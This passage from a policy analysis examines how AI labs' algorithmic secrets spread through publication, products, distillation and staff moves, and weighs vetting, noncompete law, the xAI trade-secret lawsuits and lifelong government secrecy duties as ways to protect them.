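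Vetting can do little about these moves, because wanting a better job is normal. California also generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from joining a rival. A screen for foreign ties might keep out some researchers who would later have gone to work in China, but it would also keep out many of the larger number who would have stayed.

Conversation is harder to measure. A researcher might complain to a friend at another lab about a method that failed, without thinking she has given anything away. An Epoch AI essay lists gossip among the ways knowledge spreads between labs, and its author had heard "through word of mouth" that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within about two weeks of its announcement. The story may be wrong, but it is the sort of thing people in the field tell each other. A background check does little to prevent such talk.

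### Papers, products and rivals' outputs

The most valuable techniques of the past decade got out because companies published them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with various techniques removed and measured how much more computing power each model needed to reach the same performance. Most techniques reduced the computing power needed by less than half. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew as the models got bigger. By extrapolation, the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla result together account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023. (The percentage is on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.) Google published the transformer, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla result.

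The study's estimate for large models is uncertain because it extends a trend from experiments on tiny models by around five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out any techniques that labs have kept secret, since outsiders can't test what they have never heard of.

American labs have published much less since then, but DeepSeek and other Chinese companies still describe many of their methods. Vetting doesn't affect what a company decides to publish.

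A product can also reveal a method, or at least show rivals that one exists. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has done something, others know it is possible and put real effort into it. In late 2020, DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing the broad outline of DeepMind's design but not the details of its architecture or training. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. The team matched most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without the secret details, which probably account for some of the remaining gap.

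A rival that trains its own model on a product's answers gets some of the product's abilities without learning how it was made. DeepSeek showed that this can take little data when it used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models made by Alibaba. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 84% on the same test, but only 34% on a graduate-level science test where R1 scored 72%. So the method works much less well when the model being trained is small or the task needs broad knowledge.

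Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on its Claude models' answers in this way. MiniMax allegedly gathered at least 10 million exchanges, which Epoch AI estimates could contain 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used for the Alibaba models. Labs' terms of use generally forbid this, so the labs might call it theft. Vetting employees doesn't help, because the company doing the copying is a customer.

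### How reasoning models spread

On some benchmarks, the step to reasoning models was as big an improvement as the transformer, according to a 2025 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. If any secret was worth protecting, this one was. It spread in these steps:

- **Before September 2024.** OpenAI had published research on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning, and had hired Noam Brown, who was known for game-playing AI that plans ahead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe both as public hints. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models think for longer. DeepSeek had already published, in February, the training algorithm it would later use for R1.
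- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI released o1-preview. It announced that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, and that the model did better when it had longer to think. It hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.
- **20 November 2024.** DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model.
- **January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download, with a paper explaining the method. The model made several attempts at each mathematics or coding problem, a program checked the answers, and training made the more successful kinds of attempt more likely.
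- **May 2025.** An updated R1 matched o1-preview's level on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, eight and a half months after OpenAI's release.

People still dispute how DeepSeek did it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later told the reviewers of its paper in *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though the web pages used to train the underlying model probably included some AI-generated text. Since OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, DeepSeek could not simply have collected it through the ordinary product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success partly to "distillation from reasoning models", but the only source they cite is the R1 paper, which describes how DeepSeek used R1 to train smaller models.

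Independent work explains much of how DeepSeek built R1, since DeepSeek had its training algorithm seven months before o1 came out. Every lab could then learn from the o1 announcement which direction to try. Some knowledge may also have spread through gossip or a new hire, but nobody has publicly shown that an insider carried the method from OpenAI to DeepSeek. If no insider did, even perfect vetting at OpenAI would not have delayed R1.

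DeepSeek's paper made the method public, so labs that had already worked it out and kept quiet could no longer keep it secret. When several companies know a secret, any one of them can reveal it by publishing.

### How long rivals take to catch up

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of about three months in October 2025 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, according to its *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI has put the lag at four months since January 2026. Cloutier and colleagues found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

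Government testers have found longer lags. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that open models trail by four to seven months in hacking and other cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten.

How far open models appear to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Companies can train for tests they have seen, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of coding. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 outscored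 Anthropic's Fable 5 across their own set of tests, but they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

These lags are only a rough guide to how long a secret lasts. They start at a model's release, but the company may have had the technique for much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A rival can also match a model's scores with different techniques, without learning the original ones. But another leading American lab may learn a secret well before an open model shows any sign of it, as the story about Anthropic and o1 suggests.

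### How fast methods improve

The RAND study's eight-month figure comes from data that end in 2023. Newer estimates mostly suggest faster progress:

| Estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain in a year | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) | Length of task that a model can complete, including gains from post-training | 3.5 times | 6.6 months |
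| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | One author's best guess for all training | 10 times (probably between 2 and 50) | 3.6 months (2 to 12) |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | The cheapest model yet to reach a given level | 60 times | 2 months |

The highest estimate, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures how few resources followers need to reach a level that someone else has already reached. It is therefore the most relevant figure for catching up. But because followers can train on the leaders' outputs, it does not show how fast anyone invents new methods.

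All of these numbers are unreliable. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) criticises the study behind the eight-month figure for assuming that every lab's methods are equally good at any given time. If labs with better methods also choose different amounts of computing power, the calculation can credit methods with gains that came from computing power, or the reverse. One of that study's authors, writing for Epoch AI, concedes that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

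The rate matters because it determines how much of a lead a secret provides. Suppose a secret makes training *G* times as efficient, and methods that everyone shares improve by a factor of *r* each year. A rival without the secret needs

log *G* / log *r*

years of shared progress to make up the difference. A secret that doubles efficiency is worth eight months at the RAND rate but less than four at Epoch AI's. One that makes training ten times as efficient is worth 27 months at the RAND rate and 12 at Epoch AI's.

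Because the lab with the secret also benefits from shared progress, it stays ahead by the same amount of time until a rival learns the technique or a better one replaces it. But when the field moves faster, a given secret provides a shorter lead. At Epoch AI's rate, the two-to-four-year lead that Aschenbrenner attributed to labs' secrets would shrink to one to two years.

### How much depends on a company's own methods

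If every lab soon had the same methods, companies with the same computing power would build equally good models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They explained each model's score on a broad knowledge test, MMLU-Pro, with the equation

score = *a* + *b* × log(computing power) + period effect + company effect + model effect,

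where the score is on a scale that allows for the limits at 0% and 100%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The company effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others trained at the same time with the same computing power.

Company effects explained 14% to 34% of the differences in performance, depending on which models the researchers included. Shared progress explained only 3% to 10%. The study supports the idea that companies have lasting, company-specific advantages, and Mertens and colleagues conclude that know-how may spread more slowly than people often assume.

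At the frontier, though, most of the improvement came from more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Meta's Llama 2, the best of the first. On the study's scale, that increase added 2.9 points, while shared progress added 0.7 and the company effect only 0.3. (GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which took 1.3 points off.) Companies' own methods mattered more for small, cheap models, where they contributed about as much as shared progress did.

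The company effect is a loose measure of secrets. It includes good data, skilled engineers and training on other companies' outputs, as well as any hidden technique. It also assumes that a company's advantage stays constant, so a secret that lasted six months would be attributed to one or two models rather than to the company. The results are very imprecise for the labs with the most to protect. OpenAI's estimated effect is equivalent to having about ten times as much computing power as a small developer, but the margin of error includes no advantage at all. For many closed models, the researchers had to rely on outsiders' guesses about computing power.

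They also left out reasoning models. When they added ten of them, computing power accounted for somewhat less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The data therefore exclude most of the period in which reasoning became standard and labs shifted heavily towards post-training, where a lab's own methods may matter more.

Even within a single company, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom, after allowing for computing power and release date. Some of this variation is deliberate, since a company may build a model for coding and not care how it does on a knowledge test. But it also suggests that a rival who learned a company's methods could still train a mediocre model.

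### Which secrets last

One reading of this evidence is that vetting protects very little. The transformer architecture and the Chinchilla scaling results were published, reasoning models spread within months, and open models keep catching up with closed ones in less than a year. If a secret lasts six months, a government background investigation at the recent pace of 82 days would take up nearly half that time.

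Someone who favours vetting can answer that the cases people study are the ones that spread. If OpenAI or Google had kept a technique secret since 2023, it would appear in no paper and outsiders could not count it. Some indirect evidence suggests that such secrets exist. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, use more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. If they could easily pick up the leaders' know-how from papers, products and new hires, they would need fewer experiments, though they would still need some to adapt borrowed ideas to their own models and to look for new ones.

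Long-lasting secrets are most likely to be about data. Epoch AI argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data: cleaner text, a better mixture, and examples written for particular tasks. Customers can see that a model reasons, but not what its developer removed from the training data or which mixtures failed. This knowledge also fills many pages and changes with each model, so a rival would find it harder to learn from one conversation or rediscover all at once.

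A few long-lasting secrets could account for much of the total value of a lab's know-how. Suppose a lab has ten equally useful secrets, nine of which stay exclusive for six months each and one for three years. The three-year secret provides 36 of the 90 months of exclusive use, or 40%, and leaking it early would do six times as much harm as leaking any other early. The lab would have good reason to vet the people who know that secret, but little reason to vet those who know only the others.

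In the earlier invented example, vetting was worth $2 million before allowing for the chance that the rival would learn the secret anyway. That chance might be 90% for a technique like reasoning, which is visible in the product and which several labs are already working on, so the benefit would fall to $200,000. It might be only 10% for a data recipe that no outsider can see, leaving a benefit of $1.8 million. These percentages are guesses, and a lab would have to make similar ones. It could at least consider whether a customer would notice the technique, and whether other labs' recent papers and job advertisements suggest they are close to finding it.

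## What can a lab do when a researcher leaves for a rival?

When a researcher in California leaves for a rival, her old lab can make her return its files and sue her if she gives away its secrets, but it generally can't stop her from taking the job. After she moves, the lab's vetting protects its secrets only as well as the new employer's vetting does, and the new employer may not vet anyone.

### California's ban on noncompete agreements

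A noncompete agreement bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. Most American states enforce these agreements if their length and geographical reach are reasonable, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide to California employment law, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). California has refused to since 1872. Under section 16600 of the California Business and Professions Code, a contract is void to the extent that it restrains anyone from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The few exceptions mostly concern people who sell a business or leave a partnership. They might cover the founder of a start-up that a lab buys, but not an ordinary researcher.

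Some federal courts used to allow narrow restraints that left a person free to do most work in their field. The California Supreme Court rejected that exception in Edwards v. Arthur Andersen (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm, had agreed not to do similar work for his recent clients there for 18 months after leaving. He could have worked for anyone else, but the court held the clause void. A lab therefore can't save a noncompete by limiting it to six months, or to work on language models.

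Two California laws that took effect in January 2024 made the state's ban on noncompete agreements harder to avoid. The legislature wrote the Edwards ruling into section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code and told courts to read the section broadly. It also added section 16600.5, which makes a contract that is void under the ban unenforceable "regardless of where and when the contract was signed". An employer that tries to enforce such a contract commits a civil violation, and the employee can sue.

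The new section helps a researcher who signs a noncompete in Boston and then takes a job in San Francisco. Mills and McLachlan (2023) describe it as aimed directly at employers outside California. But a Massachusetts court may still apply Massachusetts law, and it is unsettled how far California can control a contract made and performed elsewhere.

California law may also protect the best-paid researchers less. It normally stops employers from using another state's law or courts against people who work in California, but it makes an exception for employees whose own lawyers negotiated the contract. Researchers with pay packages worth millions are likely to have lawyers. Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024) calls this exception the principal loophole, although section 16600.5 may have closed it for noncompetes.

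### Why knowing a secret is not enough to block a move

A lab without a noncompete might argue that its former researcher can't help using what she knows, a theory lawyers call inevitable disclosure. In PepsiCo v. Redmond (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted this theory and kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker, the maker of Gatorade, for about five months. He knew PepsiCo's pricing and marketing plans, and the judges did not believe he could avoid using them at Quaker.

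California's Court of Appeal rejected the theory of inevitable disclosure in Whyte v. Schlage Lock (2002). Douglas Whyte had managed Schlage's sales to Home Depot, then joined Kwikset, a competing lockmaker. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The court would not bar the move merely because he seemed certain to disclose trade secrets, since that would have given Schlage the effect of a noncompete.

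The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court, has a similar limit. A judge cannot use it to prevent someone from "entering into an employment relationship". The judge may attach conditions to the new job, but only on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". The judge's order also can't conflict with state laws that protect the freedom to work.

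If a lab proves that a researcher spent three years on its data recipe, remembers all of it and will do the same work at a rival, it has shown a serious risk to the secret but has no grounds to keep her from the job. It has a much better case if it can show that she copied the recipe to a personal drive the night before she resigned.

### Exit checks, contracts and pay

A lab can still require secrecy after an employee leaves. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has its staff sign an agreement that covers know-how as well as files, according to its *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer. People who leave must return everything, delete copies from their own devices and let xAI check that they have done so, though they can't return what they remember.

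*Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises AI companies to recover devices, search security logs and get a sworn statement when someone leaves. It also recommends closer monitoring of valuable employees who are selling shares, interviewing elsewhere or hinting that they will resign. That advice fits the known thefts, in which most of the accused were changing jobs. The lawyers advise companies that hire from competitors to have new staff certify that they have brought nothing with them.

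Exit checks work less well once people know what to expect. In a lawsuit filed in July 2026, Apple alleges that Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and his colleagues gave recruits an internal Apple document describing its checks on departing staff. The recruits allegedly received it before they gave notice.

A lab can also pay researchers to delay their departure. On "garden leave", which is common in Britain, an employee who has given notice stays on the payroll but does no work. Californian employees can normally quit at any time, so a lab there would have to offer enough money for a researcher to agree to the delay. It would also struggle to penalize a researcher who refused. In Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley (1965), California's Supreme Court struck down a term that ended a retired employee's pension because he had joined a competitor.

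Stock that vests only if someone stays is legally safer, and it allegedly kept Alfozan at OpenAI longer. But someone who stays for the money can keep collecting secrets.

### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

xAI ran background checks on employees who might see its data. One of those it hired was Xuechen Li, a Chinese national with a Stanford doctorate, who joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its Grok models and worked on every part of its technology.

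xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system. He received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares the same day. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files and deleted system logs to hide what he had done. Three days later he resigned, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. On his last day he signed a form certifying that he had returned xAI's documents. According to xAI, he later admitted the copying in a handwritten statement, with his lawyer present.

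On 2 September, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to hand over his devices and accounts so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, the order barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025).

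While it lasted, this order kept Li from the job he had accepted, which a noncompete could not lawfully have done. But Lin tied the order to the files, so once they were gone, Li could work on a rival's models even though he remembered what he had learned at xAI. He would still have a duty not to disclose xAI's secrets.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), Li's lawyer conceded that Judge Lin would issue some kind of order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself. The FBI was also investigating Li, so answering xAI's questions might help prosecutors. If he stayed silent, xAI could ask the court to infer that his answers would have hurt his case. A lab that wants to find out quickly where its secrets went may therefore get fewer answers if it also calls the police.

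### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching staff and encouraging them to bring secrets with them. Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. The complaint, she wrote, "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI said that two of them had taken source code while in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, but not that the recruiter had told them to, as Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed* explains. Lin thought xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant.

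Lin gave xAI a chance to amend its complaint. xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence, but she refused on the grounds that companies should investigate before they sue (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

By the end, xAI's case rested on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, in which he allegedly disclosed how xAI had used reinforcement learning and other post-training techniques on Grok 4. He could have revealed these algorithmic secrets just by talking. On 15 June, Lin dismissed the case again, this time without leave to amend.

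Sarah Tishler, a trade secret lawyer, analyses the ruling in a collection of her articles, Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Lin held that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knew it was hearing trade secrets. xAI relied on a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have thought the word referred to OpenAI's own recruitment process. Lin also held that even if Li had disclosed secrets, OpenAI had only received them passively. To "acquire" a trade secret unlawfully under the federal act, a company has to do something active to get it.

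Judge Lin found that asking a new hire about past work does not count as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This leaves labs exposed to leaks in rivals' ordinary job interviews. A candidate who volunteers a secret risks a lawsuit, but the company that hears it is much safer unless it sought the secret or knowingly used it.

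On 13 July, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 of its legal fees. To win the fees, OpenAI has to show that the claim was baseless and that xAI brought it in bad faith. OpenAI argues that xAI sued to discourage employees from joining its rival, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). xAI gave notice of appeal the same day. As of the latest report, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026), the fee request was before Lin and the appeal was going to the Ninth Circuit.

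Companies with better evidence can do better in court. In April 2026, another federal judge in California barred an AI data company from using information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring a competitor's employee, according to Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026). Apple also makes more specific allegations in its lawsuit than xAI did. It says that Tan told candidates to bring parts and prototypes to their interviews for "show and tell", and that another former employee downloaded Apple's files after joining OpenAI. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

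Even if xAI had got past these obstacles, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. Outsiders can rarely see which ideas went into a model. In WeRide v. Kun Huang (2019), a self-driving car company persuaded a judge that a new competitor had probably used its code, partly because the competitor showed advanced driving abilities ten weeks after an employee left to join it. Tishler thinks AI companies could make similar arguments about speed, but would find it harder because all labs improve quickly.

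### Noncompetes in other places

Outside California, a lab may be able to delay a researcher's move even if she has copied nothing:

| Place | Noncompetes for a senior researcher | Pay during the restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Void | Not applicable |
| Massachusetts | Usually up to 12 months | Half of salary, or another agreed benefit |
| Florida | Up to four years for some high earners, under a 2025 law | Not required |
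| Britain | As long as a court considers reasonable, often 6 to 12 months | Not required, though some employers pay |
| China | Up to two years | Required |

Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using noncompetes for some staff in Britain. They lasted about six months for some developers on Google's Gemini models and up to a year for some senior researchers, who were paid in the meantime. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about how to get out of their noncompetes.

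How much a noncompete helps depends on how long the secret stays valuable. If the harm from a move is proportional to how long the rival can use the secret, a six-month noncompete prevents all of the harm when the secret has six months of value left, while a one-year noncompete prevents only a third of it for a data recipe with three years left. Noncompetes therefore work best for secrets that lose their value quickly, which are also the hardest to protect by vetting. But a researcher on a paid year off can still tell her friends what she knows, and nobody benefits from her work in the meantime.

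### Do bans on noncompetes help innovation?

Ronald Gilson, a law professor, made the best-known argument for California's ban on noncompetes in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). He wanted to explain why Silicon Valley had overtaken Route 128, the technology cluster around Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian had credited Silicon Valley's more open culture. Gilson thought the law had helped create that culture, because California engineers could change jobs freely and carry know-how between firms, while Massachusetts enforced noncompetes. Each firm would have liked to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's, but the ban made them all share. His argument rests on comparing the history of two regions that also differed in many other ways.

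In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer used monthly data from a national household survey to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers. The monthly rate was about 0.8 percentage points higher in Silicon Valley, a difference of roughly 40% of the average. The rate was similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that the state's ban on noncompete agreements matters as well as Silicon Valley's culture. But Californians in other industries did not change jobs more often than people elsewhere, so the ban alone can't explain the difference.

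Michigan provided a better test in 1985, when its legislature rewrote the state's antitrust law and, apparently by accident, repealed a ban on noncompetes. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming used patent records to compare inventors in Michigan, before and after the change, with those in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. Relative to the comparison group, Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers. The drop was about twice as large for those with narrow specialities or skills tied to one firm, which describes many AI researchers. However, the study misses people who never patented anything, and it can't detect a job move until an inventor files another patent.

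These two studies measure job moves rather than innovation. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei looked at innovation more directly in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), using changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. When a state made noncompetes easier to enforce by a typical amount, it had 16% to 19% fewer patents over the next ten years, weighted by how often later patents cited them. But Jeffers found in *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024) that existing knowledge-intensive firms invested more when noncompetes became easier to enforce, although fewer new firms started.

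On balance, the research suggests that California's ban on non-competes encourages innovation. It is weaker evidence about AI labs' secrets, which, unlike patents, are not published, and it doesn't measure the harm when know-how reaches a foreign rival. A secret that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic reduces OpenAI's lead but may speed up American AI as a whole. The government therefore has little reason to stop such a move unless the new employer is more likely than the old one to let the secret go abroad.

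### When only one lab vets

The new employer may well be more likely to let the secret leak. In the earlier example, a lab tells a secret to only 50 researchers, and 1 in 500 unvetted researchers would betray it, compared with 1 in 1,200 of those who pass a screen. If five of the 50 move to rivals and each shares the secret with 20 new colleagues, 150 people will know it.

| Who vets | Chance of betrayal before the moves | Chance after the moves |
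| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 10% | 26% |
| Only the first lab | 4% | 21% |
| The first lab and the rivals | 4% | 12% |

The first lab's vetting removes more than half of the risk before anyone leaves, but less than a fifth after the five researchers move. Most of the remaining risk then comes from people the lab has never met and has no right to investigate. The five researchers may have passed every check and left for good reasons.

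The last major federal attempt to regulate moves between employers would have made them easier. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule banning nearly all noncompetes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. Noncompetes are therefore still governed mostly by the states.

Congress could instead override California's ban for researchers who know certain secrets, since federal law prevails over conflicting state law. That would slow the spread of short-lived secrets, but the evidence from Michigan suggests that it would also make it harder for the specialists labs most want to hire to change jobs. It would be hard to enforce against someone who went to work abroad.

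Requiring every leading lab to vet the people who learn such secrets would address the gap more directly and still let researchers change jobs. In the example, it would cut the risk from 21% to 12%. The rule would also need to cover start-ups, because senior researchers often leave to found or join them, and a company with ten employees and few chips can have as much knowledge as the lab they left. It would not cover foreign employers. Federal policy is far from such a requirement, since the White House memorandum of June 2026 only offers help to companies that want it.

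The labs could also agree on a common standard themselves, but they would have to be careful about antitrust law. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and other technology companies over promises not to recruit one another's staff. The companies settled, and four of them later paid $415 million to end a class action by their employees. An agreement to vet new hires is different from a promise not to recruit, but if every lab refused to hire anyone who failed a shared check, a researcher who was wrongly flagged could lose her career in the field and would have good reason to sue.

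## Could lifelong secrecy duties bind people after they leave?

People who have held an American security clearance owe the government secrecy for life, wherever they work next. If AI researchers owed a similar duty, it would still apply after they moved to a rival lab that vets nobody. But the government's duty protects classified information, and most algorithmic secrets are not classified. It also works much better against disclosures in books than in conversations between colleagues.

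### What people with clearances sign

Before seeing classified information, a person signs Standard Form 312, the government's basic nondisclosure agreement. The signer promises never to pass classified information to anyone without either verifying that the recipient is authorised to receive it or getting written permission. A federal regulation (32 CFR 2003.20) requires contractors' employees to sign too, so the form can already bind someone at a private lab who needs access to the government's secrets.

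The duty to submit writings for official approval before publication, called prepublication review, comes mostly from other agreements and agency rules. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign Form 4414, which requires them to submit any writing that describes that intelligence, even a novel. The agency looks for classified information and tells the author what to cut.

Someone who breaks these promises can lose their clearance and their job. SF-312 also gives the government any money they make from an unauthorised disclosure. The criminal penalties depend on what they disclose and to whom. Publishing certain kinds of classified information carries up to ten years in prison, and passing defence information to a foreign government can carry a life sentence.

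### Marchetti, Snepp and Edgar

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 after nearly 14 years. He wrote a novel about a fictional intelligence agency, then sent magazines an article about his real experiences. The government sued to stop him from publishing without approval, and a federal appeals court largely agreed. Chief Judge Haynsworth wrote in *United States v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972) that Marchetti could have refused to sign the secrecy agreement, but then he would not have been given the job or the secrets.

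Haynsworth also ruled that the CIA could block only classified information that was not already public, and that it should respond to submissions within 30 days. Marchetti could challenge a refusal in court, but the judge would not consider whether the information deserved to be classified. The court would not enforce the oath Marchetti signed on leaving where it covered unclassified information, because that would violate his right to free speech. For the same reason, a government secrecy contract would not cover a training recipe that nobody has classified.

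Frank Snepp, another former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in Vietnam without submitting it for review. For the purposes of the lawsuit, the government conceded that the book contained nothing classified. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court still let the government take his profits, including about $60,000 in advances. They reasoned that Snepp had put secrets at risk by deciding for himself what was safe to print.

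Justice John Paul Stevens argued in dissent that the CIA would have had to approve the book as written, so Snepp's profits came from lawful work. He compared the duty to a noncompete and thought it should have to pass the same test of reasonableness. The majority replied that private competition law "simply has no bearing" on a contract that the CIA's director made under a statutory duty to protect intelligence sources. If Congress gave an agency a similar duty to protect AI secrets, the agency's contracts might therefore survive California's ban on noncompetes, but this reasoning would not protect a lab's own contracts.

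In 2019 five former employees of national security agencies challenged the whole system of prepublication review. They lost in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021), where Judge Niemeyer wrote that the rules cover a wide range of writing but let reviewers remove only a narrow part of it. The court found this a reasonable way to prevent accidental disclosure. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*.

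The Justice Department (2022) opposed that appeal, emphasising that employees sign these agreements voluntarily. The ACLU's *Reply to Brief in Opposition* (2022) countered that the agreements do not explain the review process in any detail, and that agencies change their policies after people have signed. A researcher who accepted a lifelong duty at 28 would have a similar problem, because she could not know what a reviewer would count as an AI secret when she was 50.

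### Delays and reversals

Four of the five people who sued had submitted books for review. They described waits far longer than the agencies' targets:

| Author | Agency that received the book | Target in the rules the court examined | Time the author reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timothy Edgar | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 30 days | About 3 months |
| Richard Immerman | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 30 days | About 6 months |
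| Mark Fallon | Defense Department | 30 working days | About 7 months |
| Melvin Goodman | CIA | 30 days, longer for long works | 11 months |

These people sued, so their waits may be unusually long. Reviews of Goodman's eight earlier books had typically taken less than two months each. The court did not decide whether any delay was excessive, because a few slow reviews would not make the whole system unconstitutional. A lawyer named McClanahan told Federal News Network that authors are not entitled to a decision within any set time.

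Reviewers also change their minds. Immerman appealed the cuts to his book and was eventually able to publish about 80% of the deleted material. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence* reports that the government first demanded 339 deletions from Marchetti's book, then reduced the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers. Reviewers may begin cautiously and back down when challenged. But an author who cannot sustain a long dispute may have to accept unnecessary cuts. Edgar accepted cuts partly to avoid delaying publication.

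For AI research, the delay caused by review would itself provide some protection. If a technique will be valuable for another six months, a six-month review protects it for that whole time, even if the reviewer then approves the paper in full. The same delay could make a harmless paper worthless, because other researchers might publish the result first.

### Which laws could reach a private researcher?

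The simplest approach would be to have researchers sign a secrecy agreement in return for a clearance. A lab might want its staff cleared so that they could see intelligence about spies targeting them. But the agreement would protect that intelligence, and would cover the lab's training recipe only if the government classified the recipe too.

Under the 2009 executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The order also bars the classification of basic research that has no clear connection to national security. A training method that a lab developed under a Pentagon contract might therefore be classifiable, but the same method developed with the lab's own money normally would not be.

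Haynsworth cited a 1918 Supreme Court case that is a precedent for holding a government contractor to secrecy. In that case, the government stopped a torpedo manufacturer from revealing a torpedo's details to other customers. But an AI company would be reluctant to put its best methods into a classified project if it had to restrict their use in its commercial models, and it could keep them out of the project by developing them separately.

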